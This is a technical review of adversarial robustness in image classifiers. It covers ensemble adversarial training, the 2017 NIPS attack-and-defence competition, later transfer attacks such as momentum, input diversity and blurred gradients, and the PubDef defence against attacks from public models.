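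The attacks used in the test turned out to be weak. The most damaging of the 20 were single-step FGSM attacks, because the multi-step attacks of 2017 transferred badly. Attacking all three held-out models together did no better than attacking one. Researchers later found ways to make multi-step attacks transfer, and in a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that these attacks produced an error of at least 78% on every network in the table.

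Ensemble adversarial training did not protect against white-box attacks. Under multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL, which starts with a random step, the new networks had error rates similar to those of the single-step-trained Inception v3. An earlier team had conjectured that only larger networks could withstand such attacks. Another reason may be that the procedure does very little to train the network against its own worst perturbations. Most batches contain perturbations aimed at another network, and the rest contain single-step perturbations that training can still weaken.

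### Decoupling or diversity

Ensemble adversarial training decouples the attack from the network being trained and makes the perturbations more diverse. Either change could account for the gain in robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues compared their two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks to find out whether decoupling or diversity mattered more. Adding Inception ResNet v2 as a third fixed source made the perturbations more diverse, but the worst transferred error fell only from 34.0% to 33.4%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about ±0.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The error under white-box Step-LL rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling was the main benefit and that diversity added a marginal improvement at most.

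Ensemble training partly reversed the gradient masking caused by single-step training. On Inception v3, single-step training had weakened Step-LL, cutting its approximation ratio from 19% to 7%. Ensemble training raised the ratio to 13% with two fixed sources and 18% with three. On Inception ResNet v2, the ratio was 17% without a defence, 8% after single-step training and 14% after ensemble training. Networks weakened their own perturbations less when they trained on them less often. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the jump to 43.3% to the smaller share of white-box examples in training, but reduced gradient masking may also explain part of it, because it makes a network easier to attack with a single step.

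The masking had also made a random first step more useful to an attacker than a first gradient step. After ensemble training, the attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than the one with a random first step.

They also estimated how many different directions lead to a misclassification. For 500 correctly classified images, they searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations that each used the full ℓ∞ budget and fooled the network. If the loss is roughly linear, k such perturbations can each achieve 1/√k of the effect of an FGSM perturbation, so if a network has 100 of them, a tenth of the full effect is enough to fool it. On the undefended Inception v3, about 30% of the images had more than 50 such directions. On the single-step-trained network, about 80% had none at budgets of 10/256 and above, while most of the remaining images had more than 90. Masking would produce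 many zeros like these, because the search follows the gradient. After ensemble training with two sources, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions. The search could still have missed some, because a ratio of 13% means that some masking remained.

The case for decoupling is still weaker than it looks, because no ImageNet network had exactly one fixed source. Going from no fixed sources to two adds both decoupling and diversity, and adding a third tests only whether more diversity helps. The third source may have added little diversity, as its design overlaps with that of Inception v3. Separating the two effects requires a network with one fixed source, which Tramèr and colleagues trained only on MNIST.

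### MNIST and its exceptions

The MNIST experiments used four small network designs, A to D. For each design, Tramèr and colleagues trained one network on its own FGSM perturbations, one with a single fixed source of the same design, and one with three fixed sources of different designs. They tested every network against 12 attacks with ε = 0.3, using FGSM, multi-step FGSM and PGD perturbations from new copies of A, B, C and D. Most of the source designs in the test had therefore also been sources in training, though as different copies.

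| Design | Worst error: no fixed source | one | three | Average error: no fixed source | one | three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| B | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% | 23.5% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

The results for designs A and C fit the decoupling account. A single fixed source of the same design produced most of the improvement, and two more sources added a little. Design B gained almost nothing, which also fits, since it blanks random pixels during training and had shown little gradient masking to begin with.

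D does not fit, because with one fixed source its worst error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% and its average error from 23.5% to 28.0%. With three sources, the average dropped to 15.6%. The paper names only B as an exception to its claim that the method improves robustness, although D also got worse with one source. D is a stack of fully connected layers that behaves almost linearly, so its gradients had been fairly reliable even under single-step training (its approximation ratio was 16%, against 0% for A and C). Decoupling therefore had less to improve in D, and the gain with three sources must have come from their variety. Three sources gave a lower average error than one in all four designs, so diversity seems to matter more than the ImageNet comparison suggests, at least when the sources differ as much as these do. However, the table covers only one network for each combination, and results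 for single-step training can vary a lot between random seeds.

Another team attacked ensemble-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with perturbations from a neural network trained to generate them. Tramèr and colleagues report that the ensemble-trained networks were robust to these attacks, often more so than networks trained on multi-step attacks. This is one of the few early tests in which the attack algorithm differed completely from the one used in training.

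### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised at NIPS in 2017, in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences. Each attack was a program that received an image and an ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 and returned a perturbed image. It could not query the defences. The organisers ran every defence on the output of every attack and scored each defence by its accuracy averaged over all attacks and images. Afterwards they also computed each defence's worst score, its accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

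The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was a baseline in the competition. Kurakin and Goodfellow were both co-inventors of the method and organisers of the competition. In the first development round, the network came first of 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 97.9%, so the average attack lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, which allowed attackers to compute perturbations directly from its parameters.

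The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label, and 65 attacks that aimed for a specified one. The table shows how the released network performed by then, alone and as part of other defences.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: four networks, each behind a network that removes perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
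| iyswim: random resizing and padding before the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes to the image before the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The released network was probably so weak in the worst case because attackers now had its parameters. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method of the team that won both attack tracks. For the attack that aimed for any wrong label, the team ran a multi-step attack on a weighted average of the scores of eight networks, three of which were the ensemble-trained networks from the 2017 paper on ensemble adversarial training. The released network therefore faced something close to a white-box attack, against which it had never been robust. Averaged over all defences, this attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the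 organisers' FGSM baseline.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on their network did better in the worst case than the overall winner. That is true of iyswim and Moraes, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of ensemble training. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winner averaged the scores of four networks, two of which were also ensemble-trained. The released network alone had the lowest worst-case score in the table. Random changes to the input must have contributed a great deal to the 53.6%, presumably because they disrupted perturbations that attackers had fitted closely to the released parameters. Ensemble adversarial training was popular in 2017, but the competition does not show how much it contributed to the result.

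The gap between average and worst scores matters more than the ranking. An average over about 150 attacks mostly reflects attacks of moderate strength, but a real attacker can choose the strongest one. No defence in the final round kept more than 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

### What the theorem promises

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness to new attacks. They treated defending against these attacks as domain adaptation, which means training a model on data from some sources and using it on data from another. Here the training sources are the perturbed images from each fixed network, and the new source is the perturbed images a future attacker will submit.

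Suppose there are k fixed networks. Let Aᵢ be the distribution of perturbed images, with their correct labels, that the attack on network i produces, and let A\* be the distribution that the future attack produces. The trainer draws N examples, an equal number from each Aᵢ. For simplicity the theorem leaves out unchanged images and perturbations from the network in training, though the result extends to them. It also assumes that the networks' outputs are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every network h of the chosen architecture then satisfies

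| R̂(h) − R\*(h) | ≤ disc(A_train, A\*) + 2·Rad_N + O( √( ln(1/δ) / N ) )

R̂(h) is the average loss on the perturbed training images, and R\*(h) is the expected loss under the future attack. The theorem thus limits how much R\*(h) can exceed R̂(h). The bound is useful only if the training loss is low and all the terms on the right are small.

The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample and shrinks as N grows. Rad_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of this architecture can fit random labels on N examples. If they can fit random labels easily, a low training loss is weak evidence that a network will generalise. This term also tends to zero as N grows, but large networks can often memorise random labels for an entire training set, which keeps the term far from zero at any realistic N.

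The discrepancy captures the difference between past and future attacks:

disc(A_train, A\*) = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | P_Aᵢ[h₁ = h₂] − P_A\*[h₁ = h₂] |

For each training source, the discrepancy compares how often two networks of the chosen architecture agree on that source's images with how often they agree on the future attacker's images. If they agree on 90% of the source's images and 60% of the attacker's, the difference is 0.3. The discrepancy takes the largest difference over all pairs of networks for each source, then averages these over the k sources. Agreement is the right thing to measure because, if one network in the pair labels every image correctly, the other's rate of agreement with it equals its accuracy. The discrepancy is therefore at least as large as any change in the other network's accuracy.

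With an error of 10% on the training attacks, a discrepancy of 0.2 and a total of 0.05 for the other two terms, the error under the future attack would be at most 35%. Nobody can calculate this bound for a real network, because that requires samples from an attack that doesn't exist yet and a search over every pair of networks the architecture can represent. Trying only some pairs gives a lower bound on the discrepancy, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. For a very flexible architecture, the discrepancy may be close to its maximum of 1 even for two similar attacks, making the bound on the error useless, because some pair of networks could agree on all the images from one attack and disagree on all those from the other.

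According to the paper's informal version of the theorem, the error is bounded if the future attack is not "much stronger" than the training attacks. But the formula measures difference, not strength, so a weaker attack also increases the discrepancy if it is unlike the training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explain the condition better when they say that networks should have roughly the same order of robustness against the future attack as against the training attacks. In principle the theorem also covers rotations and other kinds of change, since A\* need not respect the ℓ∞ budget, but these would probably make the discrepancy large.

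Attackers who react to the defence are the hardest case. Under the theorem, they can choose A\* after training, and they look for a distribution on which this particular network fails. If the network did well in training, that distribution also has a large discrepancy. The later transfer attack, for example, raised the error of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 27% to at least 78%. If the network's error on its training attacks was also around 27%, the right-hand side of the bound must have been at least 0.5 for that attack.

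Changing the source model alone may increase the discrepancy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adversarially trained 36 networks of many designs and found that their adversarial examples transferred much better than those of ordinarily trained networks. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite for networks trained on single-step attacks, most likely because that training weakened the perturbations. The fixed source models in their 2017 ImageNet experiments were all ordinarily trained, so an attacker's well-trained adversarial sources would be quite different from them.

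Training on more varied attacks could keep the discrepancy down, but only if they cover what the attacker does. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested this on classifiers that tell real images from synthetic ones, using several attack algorithms and several source models in training. Robustness improved, but the benefit depended heavily on how closely test conditions resembled training, and some detectors became less accurate on other kinds of perturbation. When training left out an attack that works on an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, attacks succeeded 64.1% and 66.2% of the time in two settings with mismatched datasets, more often than after training on the full set of attacks.

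### Perturbations from a network's own past

The fixed sources can also be saved copies of the network being trained, as in the gray-box adversarial training of Vivek and colleagues. Their method uses each copy in turn for a quarter of an epoch. Every batch also contains some unchanged images and some images with FGSM perturbations computed on the current network.

Saving a copy of the network each time the loss falls by a set amount is meant to provide varied perturbations, since copies from distant points in training should produce different ones. Saving at every drop of 0.4 instead of 0.2 left the finished network more vulnerable to perturbations from some of its earlier versions, as did stopping the saving too early. How long each copy stayed in use made little difference.

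To compare methods, Vivek and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on networks saved at different stages of training and recorded the finished network's lowest accuracy over these sources. They trained ensemble adversarial networks with three different sets of fixed sources, and the table gives the range across the three sets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
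|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Single-step adversarial | 56.1% | 22.9% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 54.0–56.1% | 31.0–34.8% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Gray-box adversarial | 79.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

Ensemble adversarial training looks poor here. It beat single-step training only on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, and did worse on CIFAR-100. The ensemble-trained networks were also vulnerable to perturbations from held-out models that had not finished training. On CIFAR-100, perturbations from early versions of a held-out model lowered their accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Tests that use only finished held-out models, such as those on ImageNet, can therefore overstate robustness to transfer attacks.

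The high figures for gray-box training are harder to believe. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy rises from 65.4% to 67.4% when the perturbation budget doubles, although a larger budget should never make an attacker less successful. Vivek and colleagues attribute this pattern to label leaking, a known fault of single-step training in which the perturbation reveals the correct label. The 79.3% on CIFAR-10 is also far above the roughly 50% that the best fast methods and PGD training reach under AutoAttack at the same budget, which suggests that the FGSM perturbations in the test were weak. The comparison favours gray-box training in other ways. Saved versions of a network supply adversarial examples for both its training and the test, and on CIFAR-10 the ensemble-trained networks were ResNet-34s while the gray-box network was a ResNet-18.

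## Later transfer attacks and training against public models

The ensemble-trained ImageNet networks withstood transferred attacks in 2017 partly because the multi-step attacks of that year transferred badly. Within two years, attackers had found better ways to use a source model's gradient, and their perturbations fooled the released networks on most images. Researchers later went back to training on other networks' perturbations, but used multi-step attacks and a wider variety of source models.

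### Why more steps used to transfer worse

An attacker who takes many small steps on a source model follows its loss closely, including details that other models don't share. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* measures the effect on transfer, using Inception v3 as the source and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Single-step FGSM fooled the source on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The ten-step version fooled the source on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

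The paper compares this to overfitting. The attacker trains a perturbation on the source model, which acts as the training data, while the target model acts as the test data. A perturbation that fits one source too closely works badly on other models. Attackers borrowed common remedies for overfitting, including a better optimiser, random changes to the training images, and more training data.

### Momentum

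A momentum attack steps in the direction of a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ · g⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)‖₁

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + (ε/T) · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

Here θ denotes the source model's parameters and T the number of steps. The first formula divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that one unusually large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method is the ordinary multi-step attack. Transfer was best at around μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

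Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps. The ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is +3, +2, +5 and +4. The total is always positive, so the pixel moves up at every step and uses the whole budget.

Adding momentum to the ten-step attack on Inception v3 raised its success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. The paper suggests that steadier steps may carry the attack past regions where only the source model makes mistakes. It also notes that they make the perturbation longer in the ℓ2 norm, as in the example, which alone may help it transfer. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

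### Input diversity

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and repositioned the image before computing gradients, so that the perturbation had to work at several sizes and positions. At each step, with probability 0.5, they resized the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels and placed it at a random position in a black frame 330 pixels wide. A defence that applied random resizing and padding to the input of the released ensemble-trained network had come second in the 2017 competition.

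With Inception v3 as the source and a budget of 15/255, input diversity raised the multi-step attack's success on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Xie and colleagues report an average success rate of 73.0% against the competition's top defences and official baselines, 6.6 points higher than the winning attack's.

### Translation-invariant gradients

Momentum and input diversity worked much better on ordinary networks than on defended ones. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason by mapping the image regions that most affected each network's prediction. These regions were similar across ordinary networks but different for defended ones. A perturbation fitted to an ordinary source network may therefore miss the regions important to a defended target.

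Their remedy was to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(θ, Tᵢⱼ(x + δ), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would require 225 gradients at every step.

Dong and colleagues found a shortcut. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the gradients at the two should also be nearly the same. The attacker can then compute one gradient on the unshifted image, shift that gradient 225 ways and average the results. This is the same as blurring the gradient with a 15 × 15 grid of weights W. The single-step version is

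x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∗ stands for the blurring operation, convolution. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction, so the perturbation has smooth patches instead of fine noise. Momentum averages the gradient over steps, whereas this method averages it over neighbouring pixels. Success against defended networks rose as Dong and colleagues enlarged the grid, and levelled off beyond 15 × 15. For attacks on ordinary networks they used a smaller grid of 7 × 7, because those networks rely on much the same regions as the source.

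### The ensemble-trained networks under the new attacks

All three teams tested the three ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues had released, and reported success rates, the share of attacked images that a network misclassified. The momentum and input-diversity teams used only images that every tested network classified correctly without an attack. This makes success rates lower than the 2017 error rates, which include the 20–24% of images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. The worst transferred attack of 2017 added 6.8 to 10.4 points to that 20–24%.

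Ensemble adversarial training gave substantial protection against transfer attacks at first. Attacks using momentum and a single ordinary source network had success rates of 7.8% to 26.1%. Attacks combining momentum with input diversity did best when the source was a 152-layer ResNet, fooling the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on 35.2% and 29.4% of images and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 19.0%. The same perturbations fooled ordinary networks on 75–79% of images.

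That protection largely disappeared once attackers blurred their gradients and used several source networks together. Dong and colleagues averaged the scores of four ordinary networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and the 152-layer ResNet) and attacked the average with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the attacks' success rates. The input-diversity attack appears to include momentum as well.

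| Attack on the four averaged networks | Inception v3, two fixed sources | Inception v3, three fixed sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| FGSM, blurred gradient | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum, blurred gradient | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Input diversity | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity, blurred gradient | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

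Blurring alone more than doubled the momentum attack's success on the Inception ResNet v2, which had been the most robust of the three in 2017. The lowest figure in the last row, 78.0%, matches the figure in the note Tramèr and colleagues added to their paper in 2020. The strongest attack succeeded about as often against five other defences, and its average success rate over all eight was 82%.

Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, which served as source models for the attacks, had also been fixed sources in ensemble adversarial training, and the attackers probably used the same public copies. Inception ResNet v2 was the most effective single source for Dong and colleagues' attack. It fooled the ensemble-trained network of the same design on 59.5% of images, although that network had trained on single-step perturbations from this source. Training on single-step perturbations from a source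 thus gave little protection against perturbations that a different algorithm computed from the same source.

Attackers evidently did not need defended source models either. To attack each ensemble-trained network, the momentum paper crafted adversarial examples against the average of six others, including the other two ensemble-trained ones. These attacks succeeded 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, less often than those Dong and colleagues later made with momentum and four ordinary networks. The two tests used different images and numbers of steps, so this doesn't prove that the defended sources made the attack worse.

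Switching to the ℓ2 norm made the six-network attack much stronger, raising its success rates to 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4%. The ℓ2 budget equalled the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 16/255, but the attacker could change some pixels more than others. These perturbations can exceed the ℓ∞ limit used to train the networks, so they test robustness to a different kind of change.

Ensemble adversarial training turned out not to protect against transfer attacks in general, at least at this budget, although the evidence from 2017 had supported the claim that it did. The networks had learned to resist the perturbations that attackers could transfer at the time.

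### The sign function

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) list eight later attacks that build on momentum, and object that all of them use only the sign of the gradient or of its running total. These attacks therefore move every pixel equally far at each step, however small its gradient has become. On some simple problems, such steps never settle at the maximum.

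The sign function divides a number by its own size, so sign(g) equals g / √(g²). Tao and colleagues replace the divisor with the square root of a running average of g² over the steps, so pixels whose momentum has faded move less. For example, if a pixel's momentum drops from 4 to 1 and the average weights both steps equally, the second update is 1 / √((16 + 1)/2), or about 0.34, where the sign function would give 1.

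Tao and colleagues prove that the method converges on convex problems, where an attacker cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the evidence for better transfer comes from their experiments. They report that one version transfers better than any other optimisation-based attack they know of. Defenders who train on today's transfer attacks can expect these attacks to keep improving.

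### A rotation before the attack

Most of these attacks stayed within the ℓ∞ budget, but in their MNIST test, Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit before the attack, which cut accuracy to 65%. They tested two models that had been very robust to ℓ∞ changes: the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and an ordinary network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Neither had gone through ensemble adversarial training.

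The rounding model explains why ℓ∞ robustness is so easy to achieve on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can brighten a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, but it still rounds to 0. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5, and these make up about 6% of an average image, or 47 of its 784 pixels. Without adversarial training, the rounding model had an error of at most 11.4% under white-box multi-step FGSM, similar to that of the PGD-trained network.

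Rotation did little harm on its own, but it helped the attack. A likely reason, at least against the rounding model, is that rotating a digit blurs its edges and creates more grey pixels for the attacker to push across the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a trainer could add rotated images to the training set, but they leave open whether anyone can list every kind of change an attacker might make.

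### PubDef and its narrower attacker

The attacks of 2018 and 2019 do not show whether training on transferred perturbations is flawed in principle or whether only Tramèr and colleagues' version of it failed. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) revived the approach in *PUBDEF* for a more limited attacker. This attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a model or send the target the many queries that a query attack needs. The transfer attacker in the 2017 paper, by contrast, trains their own source model.

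Sitawarin and colleagues argue that other measures can deal with the attacks they exclude. A company can keep its model's parameters secret, return labels instead of scores, and watch for suspicious series of queries. These measures don't stop someone who downloads a public model, computes a perturbation on it and submits the result once. They also argue that developers will not deploy ordinary adversarial training because it lowers accuracy on unchanged images too much.

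Under these rules, the attacker chooses from a finite list of attacks, each pairing one source model with one algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues tested 24 source models and 11 algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks. The algorithms include PGD, momentum, input diversity, blurred gradients and combinations of these. They scored each defence by its lowest accuracy across the 264 attacks, a much harder test than the average score in the 2017 competition.

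### The game between attacker and defender

Because the list of attacks was finite, Sitawarin and colleagues could describe the problem as a game. In the simple version, the defender trains one network against each attack and then chooses which network classifies the input, while the attacker chooses an attack. The defender's payoff is the resulting accuracy.

Suppose one network keeps 90% accuracy under a first attack and 50% under a second, and another network does the reverse. A defender who always uses the first network gets 50%, because the attacker will choose the second attack. A defender who chooses between the networks by coin toss averages 70% under either attack. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such games have a best random strategy for each side, and linear programming can find it. For four CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD perturbations from four public models,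 the best strategy gave the defender 73.0% accuracy.

The defender can do better by training one network against all the attacks:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image after attack i, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that attack. When all four attacks were equally likely, a single network kept 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy under them. In the simple game, the defender had to choose between specialists, although one network could learn to resist all four attacks.

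No known efficient method finds the best strategies in this larger game, so PubDef approximates them. In the simplest version, the trainer picks one source model at random at each training step and uses its PGD perturbations. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, PubDef uses no perturbations generated from the network being trained.

Computing the perturbations in advance also makes training faster. If one epoch of ordinary adversarial training takes time T, PubDef needs 16T to prepare four versions of each perturbation from four sources, and then 0.2T per epoch. Over 50 epochs this totals 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. The total excludes the time taken to train the source models, which other people have already done.

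### One source for each type of training

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the training method was the most important property of a source model. They sorted the public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm, and training for robustness to everyday corruptions such as noise and blur. PubDef trains against one model from each group. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it uses only three sources, because public models with ℓ2 adversarial training were hard to find.

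Leaving out one group on CIFAR-10 lowered worst-case accuracy as follows.

| Sources in training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under the worst of 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without ordinary training | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without ℓ∞ adversarial training | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without ℓ2 adversarial training | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without corruption training | 94.9% | 56.9% |

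In every case the most damaging attack came from the group missing from training. Protection carried over between some groups, but only in one direction. Networks kept over 80% accuracy under attacks from the ℓ∞ group when trained against a single ℓ2 source, and under attacks from the ordinary group when trained against a single corruption-trained source. Training against an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group.

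Increasing the number of sources from 4 to 8, 12 or all 24 by adding more of the same kinds raised worst-case accuracy by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about one point. This helps explain why, in 2017, a third fixed source made the ensemble-trained Inception v3 almost no more robust. All three of its sources were ordinarily trained, so the third belonged to a group, as PubDef defines them, that was already included. Diversity may matter a great deal when it comes from different kinds of training.

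### Accuracy against public models

The main results are worst-case figures over the 264 attacks. The adversarially trained baselines are the most robust networks of the same architecture on RobustBench. DVERGE and TRS are ensemble defences that train several networks to fail in different ways, here combined with adversarial training.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: unchanged | worst attack | CIFAR-100: unchanged | worst attack | ImageNet: unchanged | worst attack |
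|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef is far ahead on worst-case accuracy and loses only 0.2 points on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. The paper also gives 62% and 62.3% for ImageNet, because Sitawarin and colleagues trained several versions. Training on all the sources at every step gave 62.3%, giving more weight to the attacks that currently caused the highest loss gave 63.0%, and picking one source at random gave 58.6%.

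The lead over adversarial training may be exaggerated on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because the 24 source models on both datasets include a network that seems to be the baseline itself. The paper defines a transfer attack as one on a different model, so if the tests did run the baseline's own perturbations against it, the baseline faced a white-box attack. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, since the baseline kept 57.6% accuracy under a query attack with 1,000 queries but only 36.2% under the transfer attacks. A company that adversarially trained a private network would not be exposed to such a white-box attack. The lead of 19.8 points on CIFAR-10 is more trustworthy because the source models there don't include the baseline.

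The comparison also leaves out ensemble adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much PubDef improves on the 2017 method.

### Seen and unseen attacks

PubDef trains only on PGD perturbations from its three or four sources, which leaves at least 260 of the 264 attacks out of training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the worst attack from training and 88.6% under the worst unseen attack. Accuracy fell only when an attack combined a new source with a new algorithm. Under the worst unseen attack, it fell from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet.

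The most damaging ImageNet attack combined momentum with input diversity, blurred gradients and other changes to the image, and used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its source. But across the datasets, plain PGD usually did better than most of the more elaborate algorithms, so the methods that had defeated the ensemble-trained networks in 2019 were much less of a problem for PubDef. Attacking several networks at once, as in 2019, did not help either. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy under the best of 33 attacks that each averaged four CIFAR-10 sources, which was higher than its accuracy under the best single-source attack. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try the more sophisticated multi-network attacks of 2023.

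Some of the "unseen" attacks influenced the design of the defence, even though they were absent from training. Sitawarin and colleagues started with the most robust public model in each group except the ordinarily trained one. They then tested the trained network against every public model and swapped in any model that did more damage than the chosen source from its group, which happened once each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also compared six versions of the training loss under the same 264 attacks and reported ones that performed well.

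Their experiments with random sources give a more cautious estimate. When they drew one source at random from each group, worst-case accuracy averaged 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% on CIFAR-100, still above adversarial training. When the draw could miss a group, the CIFAR-10 average was 62.9%, below the adversarially trained network's 68.8%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space the budget allows. The average cosine similarity between two perturbations of the same image was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 within the ℓ2 group. For three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within each of these groups. This is less striking given that four sources and 11 algorithms produce only 44 perturbations per image. The explanation also fails for ordinarily trained sources. PubDef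 withstood their perturbations too, although these had a similarity of just 0.04.

### White-box and query attacks

PubDef has no robustness to white-box attacks. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the defence fails if an attacker obtains the parameters, for example by extracting them from software on a customer's device.

Used alone, training against public models is also weak against query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the score-based Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image, first without and then with an existing defence that adds random noise to each query. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy without noise and with the stronger of two noise levels.

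| Network | No attack | Square Attack | No attack, with noise | Square Attack, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. Much of this robustness comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended network's robustness from 0.2% to 66.2%. Adding this much noise to resist query attacks also lowers PubDef's accuracy on unchanged images by 7.2 points, which removes most of its advantage on those images. Square Attack was not designed to overcome added noise, and an attacker could try averaging the scores from repeated queries.

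PubDef remains vulnerable to query attacks even when its scores are hidden. Attacks that use only the predicted label, again with 1,000 queries, needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.047 to fool PubDef on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.028 for the undefended network and 0.154 for the adversarially trained one.

### Attackers who train their own source

The assumption that attackers cannot train a model is the weakest part of PubDef's case. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker with enough money could collect images, label them by paying people or using the target model's predictions, and train a private source model. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the training images are already public. Tramèr and colleagues had already cited work in which attackers trained such a model using the target's predictions and only a small number of their own images.

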